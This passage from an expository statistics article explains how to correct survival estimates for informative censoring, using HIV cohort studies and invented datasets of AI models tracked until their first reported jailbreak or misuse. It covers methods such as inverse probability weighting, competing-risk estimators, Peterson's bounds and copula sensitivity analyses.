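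The most direct check is to find out what happened to the subjects who left. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) reports such a check in Zambia, where clinics had lost contact with 17% of 165,464 patients. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of the lost patients by telephone and in person, and found out whether 2,163 of them were alive. About 17% of the lost patients had died. Including these results raised estimated two-year mortality from 1.9% to 7.0% overall, and from 2.1% to 8.3% among patients who had recently started treatment.

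Some of the Zambian patients had stopped coming to the clinic because they had died, so part of the error came from undetected deaths. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART*, another study of HIV treatment, describes informative censoring as a problem in which patients lost to follow-up are at high risk of having died. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, an analysis of five other African programmes, had to assume how much higher mortality was among lost patients. Its adjustments raised estimated mortality by 27% to 73%.

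Losing a large share of subjects sometimes causes little bias. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2014), in *Loss to Clinic and Five-Year Mortality among HIV-Infected Antiretroviral Therapy Initiators*, followed 7,183 patients in the United States, 46% of whom had a gap of at least 12 months in their clinic visits within five years. National death records covered all the patients, including those who had stopped coming. After adjustment for differences between the groups, patients who stopped coming had 1.18 times the five-year mortality of those who stayed (95% interval 0.92 to 1.50). Edwards and colleagues think many of the patients who stopped coming had moved to another clinic.

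A tracker of jailbreak reports could run a similar check by randomly sampling the models it had stopped following and searching for reports published since then. This would work for open weights and for services still running, but not for a model that its developer has switched off everywhere, because nobody can observe how long that model would have gone without a reported jailbreak if it had stayed online.

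## What can be estimated once independence fails?

If popularity makes models both more likely to have a reported jailbreak or misuse and more likely to leave observation, a researcher who has recorded popularity can correct the bias. If the shared cause was not recorded, the data alone give only a range for the survival probability, and narrowing that range requires an assumption about the models that left.

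### Separate curves for popular and obscure models

In the two-group example, true survival at day 100 was 0.520. The pooled Kaplan-Meier estimate tended to 0.652 when only popular models left early and to 0.342 when only obscure ones did. But within each group, leaving had nothing to do with risk. A curve for the popular models alone therefore tends to 0.135 at day 100, and a curve for the obscure ones to 0.905, however quickly either group leaves. Each group made up half of the releases, so overall survival is

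½ × 0.135 + ½ × 0.905 = 0.520

The two curves must be averaged using each group's share of models at release. If popular models retire at a rate of 0.02 a day, only about 9 of the original 500 are still at risk on day 100, compared with 452 obscure ones. Weighting the curves by the day-100 shares would give a survival estimate of 0.89, which is further from the truth than the pooled estimate.

Precision is also limited because the end of the popular models' curve depends on the roughly nine models left but still counts for half of the result. Dividing models into finer groups makes this worse, and a dataset with four reports can't support five popularity bands.

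Separate curves can also be weighted to estimate survival for a different mix of models. If only 10% of next year's releases are popular and the hazards stay the same, survival at day 100 will be 0.1 × 0.135 + 0.9 × 0.905, or 0.828.

The correction doesn't always matter much. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated the bias for many invented populations and found large errors only when censoring was heavy and closely tied to risk. In one example, the population had five equal groups with death rates from 1 to 5, and each group's censoring rate was twice its death rate. About two thirds of the subjects were censored, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate converged to 0.480 when true survival was 0.40. When the same censoring rates were assigned to the groups in reverse order, it converged to 0.318. In real data on 167 prostate cancer patients,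 adjusting for eight characteristics changed the curve by at most 0.006. A tracker of AI models could easily have censoring that is both heavy and tied to risk, since most models never get a report and researchers have little reason to keep checking the obscure ones.

Groups also have to be based on popularity at release. Using later popularity would repeat the mistake that made Academy Award winners seem to live longer. But popularity at release may be a poor measure for a model that becomes famous in its fourth month.

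### Weighting the models that remain

Inverse probability of censoring weighting can adjust for popularity that changes over time. It gives extra weight to models that stayed under observation even though similar models tended to leave. James Robins developed the idea after clinicians noticed that patients who stopped coming to the clinic differed from the others on important risk factors. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), he treated censoring as a treatment given over time and asked what would have happened if nobody had been censored.

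The calculation starts with a statistical model of leaving. A common choice is a logistic regression in which each row is one AI model in one month. The regression estimates the chance that the model leaves observation that month, given its age, its downloads so far and anything else that might matter. Suppose an AI model is losing users, and its estimated chances of leaving in its first three months are 2%, 5% and 20%. Its chance of remaining under observation for all three is

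0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.745

Its weight after three months is 1/0.745, or 1.34, so it represents itself and about a third of another model that left with the same history.

The last step is to recompute the Kaplan-Meier product with weights instead of counts. The factor at each event time becomes

1 − (total weight of the models with a report) / (total weight of the at-risk set)

In the two-group example with early retirement of popular models, 68 popular and 476 obscure models are at risk on day 50. A popular model has a 36.8% chance of remaining that long, so each of the 68 has a weight of 2.72. Together they count as 184 models, which is how many popular models would have been at risk if none had retired. The obscure models never leave early and keep a weight of 1. The weighted hazard is

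(184 × 0.02 + 476 × 0.001) / 660 = 0.0063

This is the hazard without any retirements. Without weights, the calculation would give 0.0034. Repeating the weighted calculation at every event time gives a curve that tends to 0.520 at day 100.

Weighting changes the estimated hazard only if the weights differ between patients. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on COVID-19 deaths in hospital, introduces the method with an example of 100 patients, of whom 80 go home before day 30, so each of the remaining 20 counts as five. If all 20 had that same weight, the five would cancel from the numerator and denominator of the hazard, leaving it unchanged. Correcting the bias therefore requires knowing which patients were more likely to go home.

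Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, used the weights in a trial where many patients had switched treatments or stopped. They deliberately censored each patient at the first switch or stop, then weighted those who continued using measures of prognosis that changed over time. A study of jailbreaks could similarly estimate how long the original safeguards would have lasted by censoring each service at its first safeguard update and giving more weight to similar services that had not yet updated. This would fail if developers updated their safeguards because of jailbreaks that only they knew about.

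That failure breaks the most important assumption, which is that among AI models with the same recorded history, those that leave the study have the same later risk as those that stay. *Selection bias due to loss to follow up in cohort studies* (Howe, Cole and colleagues, 2016) calls this conditional exchangeability. The data can't confirm it. The method also needs a correct statistical model of leaving, and every kind of AI model in the study must have some chance of remaining under observation.

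If all of this holds, the weights can remove almost all of the bias. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation*, simulated data in which two recorded characteristics affected both the event and the censoring, and only 27% of subjects had an observed event. True survival was 0.317 at the latest time they examined. With 5,000 subjects, the ordinary Kaplan-Meier estimate was too high by 0.134 on average, while the weighted estimate was almost exactly right.

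The advantage was smaller with 100 subjects, because the weights make the estimate more variable. The typical error at the latest time was 0.163 for the ordinary estimate and 0.124 for the weighted one. At the earliest time, the ordinary estimate was too high by only 0.009 on average and was slightly more accurate than the weighted one, with a typical error of 0.028 compared with 0.033. These results overstate the weighted estimate's accuracy, since Chen and colleagues used the true chances of remaining under observation, which a real study would have to estimate.

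How the weights enter the formula also matters. Chen and colleagues tested alternatives to the weighted product. A simple weighted average at each time produced a survival curve that rose at some point in 9.2% of the small-sample runs. Another alternative used only the subjects with an observed event. When follow-up ended for everyone at a fixed date, its estimate at the latest time tended to 0.092 instead of 0.317, because it left out every subject whose event would have come after that date. A tracker of AI models always has such a closing date, so the weighted product is the safer choice.

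Weighting becomes unreliable when almost all models of some kind leave follow-up. If the researcher stops following 99% of obscure models by day 50, only about five remain, each with a weight of 100. If one of the five gets a report, the survival estimate falls by 15%. If none does, the curve does not reflect the risk to the 476 obscure models that the five represent. Capping the weights makes the curve steadier but brings back some of the bias.

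If the researcher drops every model with fewer than 200 downloads on day 30, weighting cannot help, because none remain to represent those dropped. The researcher can either estimate survival only for models at or above the threshold, or go back and search for reports on a random sample of those below it. Howe and colleagues suggest methods that also model the event, but for a group with no follow-up, the results would come entirely from the statistical model.

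### Counting queries instead of days

Another approach is to measure time by something other than the calendar. In reliability engineering, "time" can be any quantity that never decreases as calendar time passes, such as the number of cycles a machine has run or the kilometres a car has driven (Lindqvist, 2006, *Competing Risks*). For a deployed model, it could be the number of user queries or attempted attacks.

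Suppose that each popular model in the two-group example receives 20,000 queries a day and each obscure one 1,000. Their hazards are 0.02 and 0.001 a day, so both groups have a hazard of one report per million queries. Because the risk per query is the same, early retirement of popular models no longer biases a curve plotted against queries. Survival after a million queries is 0.37 in both groups, although a popular model reaches that number in 50 days and an obscure one in 1,000.

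When time is measured by use, the curve estimates how much use a model gets before its first report. This compares safeguards more fairly than calendar time does, because a model doesn't look fragile just for having more users. To predict when a report will come, a developer also needs a forecast of daily use.

The query clock works only if a query carries the same risk whichever model receives it. If one query in 100 to obscure models is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 to popular ones, the two groups will have different hazards per query even with identical safeguards. Counting attempted attacks would be better, but attempts differ in skill, and developers can count only the attempts they detect, which will tend to leave out those that got past the safeguards.

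Reporting delays also distort survival times measured in queries. If someone publishes a jailbreak 30 days after finding it, the popular model will have received another 600,000 queries in the meantime and the obscure one only 30,000. Counting queries up to the publication date would make the popular model look much more durable. The count should stop on the day of discovery, if that date is known.

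Most outsiders can't see the query counts, which are in developers' private logs, and public download totals are a poor substitute. Even the developer can't count queries to an open-weight model, because people run copies on their own computers. A developer could publish a query clock without revealing much about its business by giving the approximate number of queries up to the day of each first report, and the totals so far for models without one.

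### Retirement as a competing event

The previous methods estimate what would happen if models did not leave. For a model that its developer has switched off, this means imagining that it stayed online. We can instead estimate how many models will get a report before retirement, given the rate at which developers actually retire them.

Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call these the risk under elimination of competing events and the risk without elimination. One minus the Kaplan-Meier estimate gives the risk under elimination if censoring by retirement is independent. The Aalen-Johansen estimator gives the risk without elimination. At each report time, it multiplies the share of models with neither a report nor a retirement so far by the chance that one of them gets a report, and then adds up the results:

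F̂(t) = Ŝ₀(t₁) × d₁/n₁ + … + Ŝ₀(tₖ) × dₖ/nₖ

Here Ŝ₀(t₁) is the estimated share of models that are still online without a report just before t₁.

In the dataset of 12 invented models, suppose the four whose observation ended on days 20, 45, 60 and 90 were retired. Just before day 75, six of the 12 were still online without a report, and one of them got a report that day. This adds ½ × 1/6, or 1/12, to the estimated probability of a report by day 100. The other three reports also add 1/12 each, so the estimate is 4/12, or 0.333.

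One minus Kaplan-Meier gives 0.383. On day 75, this calculation multiplies the same 1/6 by 0.741 instead of one half, on the assumption that most of the models retired by then would otherwise still have been online without a report.

Because there were no other exits before day 100, the Aalen-Johansen estimate equals the share of models with a report. The two would differ if, for example, the researcher had stopped tracking the day-20 model while it was still online. The estimate would then be 0.352, because that model could still have had a report later.

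The Aalen-Johansen estimate remains correct even if retirement is related to risk. When only popular models retire in the two-group example, the estimate tends to 0.293 at day 100, which is the true share of models that get a report before retirement. One minus Kaplan-Meier tends to 0.348, which matches neither that share nor the share that would have had a report if no models had retired (0.48).

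A team that handles reports on live services needs the 0.293, because it will never have to deal with reports prevented by retirement. But the figure is a poor measure of safeguards. A developer that retired every model after a week would have very few reports, however weak its safeguards were. The same problem affects comparisons. If a new filter is so expensive to run that developers retire the models that use it early, those models will have fewer reports even if the filter blocks nothing. Young and colleagues describe a medical version, in which a prostate cancer treatment could appear to prevent cancer deaths because it causes deaths from heart disease. Showing the probability of retirement next to the probability of a report makes it easy to see when early retirement could explain a low number of reports.

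Retirement counts as a competing event only if it makes a first report impossible, which depends on how the study defines a first report. After a developer switches a model off, someone can still publish a jailbreak they found months earlier. A study should therefore either count only reports published while the model was available, or keep searching after retirement and date the event by when the jailbreak or misuse occurred. A temporary suspension, such as Claude Fable 5's 19 days offline, isn't a competing event because the event can still occur once service resumes.

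People who have copies of a model's downloadable weights can still jailbreak or misuse them after official support ends, and others may keep sharing the files after the developer deletes the original page. If an analyst records such a model as retired, the Aalen-Johansen estimator treats a later report as impossible. The model should stay in the at-risk set for as long as somebody is searching for reports on it, and be censored when the search stops. The hosted service that ran the same weights can still have its own retirement date.

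### When nobody has recorded what attracts attackers

Downloads and queries may not capture what attracts attackers. A model's hacking skill or its reputation among jailbreakers could affect both its risk and its date of withdrawal. The researcher can't tell from the data whether this is happening, no matter how many models they follow.

Each model has a time at which it would get its first report and a time at which it would leave observation, but we see only the earlier of the two. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that for any pattern of observed times and outcomes, some population in which the two times are independent would produce exactly the same pattern. Overgaard and Hansen published a similar result much later.

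His example shows how large the error can be. The true hazard of the event is a constant 0.1, so survival at time 5 is 0.607. But subjects who would stay under observation longer tend to have their events sooner. An analyst with unlimited data who assumed independence would estimate survival at 0.174. If this tendency were weaker, the estimate would be 0.472. In both cases, the fitted model would match the data exactly.

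The theorem applies when the only data are the times and whether each ended in an event. Recorded characteristics can provide evidence against independence, for example when separate curves show that popular models have both higher risk and earlier exits. Assuming particular shapes for the distributions can also make it possible to estimate the dependence. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter* (Zhang, Jung and Nam, 2026) does this with exponential, Weibull and log-normal curves. Zhang, Jung and Nam note that the usual likelihood estimates can be unstable, and their method begins by choosing among four broad ranges of correlation. The estimate depends on the assumed shape being right, and nobody yet knows what shape the times to first reports follow.

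It is still possible to put limits on survival without any assumption about dependence. In 1976, Arthur Peterson derived bounds from two extreme cases. In the worst case, every model that left would have had a report immediately afterwards. In the best case, none of them would have had one by the date in question. Lindqvist writes the bounds as

share with a report by t ≤ Pr(T ≤ t) ≤ share with a report or an exit by t

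By day 100, four of the 12 models had a report and another four had left follow-up without one. The probability of a report by then is therefore between 4/12 and 8/12, and survival is between 0.333 and 0.667. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 0.617 is close to the top of this range. On day 30, when only one model had left, the bounds on survival were much narrower, from 0.667 to 0.750.

More data doesn't make the bounds converge to a single value. In the two-group example with early retirement of popular models, they approach 0.462 and 0.707 at day 100. This range includes the true 0.520, but also the misleading 0.652. With only 12 models there is also sampling error, which the bounds don't account for, so a confidence interval for survival that assumed nothing about dependence would have to extend below 0.333 and above 0.667.

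### Assuming how strong the dependence is

The extremes behind Peterson's bounds, such as every model that left observation being about to have a report, are seldom plausible. An analyst can narrow the range by stating an assumption about how strongly leaving and risk are related, and showing how the estimate changes with that assumption.

Zheng and Klein proposed the copula-graphic estimator in 1995 for cases where the event time and the censoring time are dependent. A copula is a formula for how two quantities vary together, separate from how each behaves by itself. Zheng and Klein proved that if the copula linking the two times is known, the data determine the survival function. The Kaplan-Meier estimator assumes independence, which is one choice of copula.

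Rivest and Wells (2001), in *A Martingale Approach to the Copula-Graphic Estimator for the Survival Function*, derived an explicit formula for the estimate. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, write it for N subjects as

Ŝ(t) = φ⁻¹( Σ [φ((nⱼ − dⱼ)/N) − φ(nⱼ/N)] )

The sum covers the event times up to t, and the function φ defines the copula. With φ(u) = −log u, the times are independent and the formula reduces to Kaplan-Meier. The Clayton copula, which is suitable when early reports tend to go with early exits, has φ(u) = u^(−θ) − 1. A larger θ means stronger dependence.

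Kendall's tau is an easier way to express the strength. It is the share of pairs of models in which the one with the earlier report time would also leave earlier, minus the share in which it would leave later. A tau of 0.5 means that the order matches in 75% of pairs. For the Clayton copula, this corresponds to θ = 2. The four reports in the 12-model dataset then contribute 0.190, 0.250, 0.472 and 1.760 to the sum, for a total of 2.672, and survival at day 100 is

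(1 + 2.672)^(−1/2) = 0.522

With a weaker tau of 0.2, the estimate is 0.591. If obscure, low-risk models tend to leave first, the dependence is negative. The Frank copula can represent this, and with a tau of −0.5 it gives 0.661.

Justifying a value of tau is the hard part. Few people have a view on how often two models would leave in the same order as their reports, because no one can observe both times for the same model. The choice of copula also matters, because two copulas with the same tau can make the dependence strongest at different ages. The Clayton copula, for instance, makes it especially strong between the earliest reports and the earliest exits.

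Slud and Rubinstein's sensitivity analysis is easier to explain to people who know the models. It uses an assumed ratio of the hazard among models that have left observation to the hazard among models of the same age still under observation. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan-Meier curve.

Suppose the factor is 2. On day 75, one of six models at risk had a report, so the odds of a report were 1 to 5. For a model that had left earlier, the method doubles the odds to 2 to 5, which gives it a 5/7 chance of getting past that day. On day 30, the odds were 1 to 8, and doubling them gives a chance of 8/10. The total number of survivors at day 100 is then

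| Models | Estimated number without a report at day 100 |
|---|---|
| Four still under observation | 4 |
| One that left on day 20 | 8/10 × 5/7 = 0.571 |
| Two that left on days 45 and 60 | 2 × 5/7 = 1.429 |
| One that left on day 90 | 1 |
| Total | 7 |

Dividing 7 by 12 gives a survival of 0.583, compared with 0.617 under independence. Halving the odds instead gives 0.639, and a factor of 5 gives 0.526. An infinite factor gives 0.417, which is still above Peterson's 0.333. The gap remains because no model had a report between day 90 and day 100, so the estimated hazard in those days is zero, and multiplying it has no effect on the model that left on day 90.

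For 12 models, these changes are small compared with the 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.84, but in a larger dataset they could easily be the main source of uncertainty. Among the 167 prostate cancer patients, the Kaplan-Meier estimate at 30 months was 0.577. Factors from 0.5 to 2 gave a range of 0.550 to 0.595, much narrower than Peterson's bounds of 0.449 and 0.617.

A range of one half to 2 may be too narrow for AI models. When popular models retire early in the two-group example, doubling the retired models' hazard lowers the estimate at day 100 only from 0.652 to 0.611. A factor of 5 gives 0.540, which is still above the true 0.520. The true factor rises from 1.9 at release to almost 6 by day 50, because the retired models are all popular, with a hazard of 0.02 a day, while obscure models make up more and more of the group still under observation.

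Evidence can help a researcher choose the factor's range. Slud and Rubinstein suggest comparing the known risk factors of the subjects who left with those of the subjects who stayed. For deployed models, these could include downloads, capabilities and press coverage. Tracing a random sample of the models that left, as health workers did with patients in Zambia, would be better still because it measures the factor directly. If the researcher has already adjusted for popularity, a narrower range may be reasonable, because the factor has to cover only the remaining differences between equally popular models.

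An analyst can also start from a conclusion and calculate how much riskier the departed models would have to be to overturn it. For example, a developer might say that more than half of its models go 100 days without a report. In the 12-model dataset, the estimate would fall below one half if the departed models were more than about 7.6 times as risky. Someone who thinks they were at most three times as risky can then accept that the estimate stays above one half, though the confidence interval still includes values well below it.

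Each method replaces the assumption of fully independent censoring with a different one. None of them can recover misuse that never becomes public.

| Method | Data needed | Assumption that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Separate curves, averaged by share at release | popularity of every model at release | within each group, leaving is unrelated to later risk |
| Inverse probability weighting | exposure history up to each model's exit | models with the same history have the same later risk, and some of every kind remain |
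| Query or attempt clock | running count of queries or attacks for each model | at the same count, models that leave have the same later risk as those that stay |
| Aalen-Johansen estimator | date and reason for each exit | retirement rules out the event, and other exits are independent |
| Peterson's bounds | dates of reports and exits | none about how leaving and risk are related |
| Copula-graphic estimator | dates of reports and exits | the chosen copula and its strength are right |
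| Hazard factor for departed models | dates of reports and exits | the true factor lies within the stated range |
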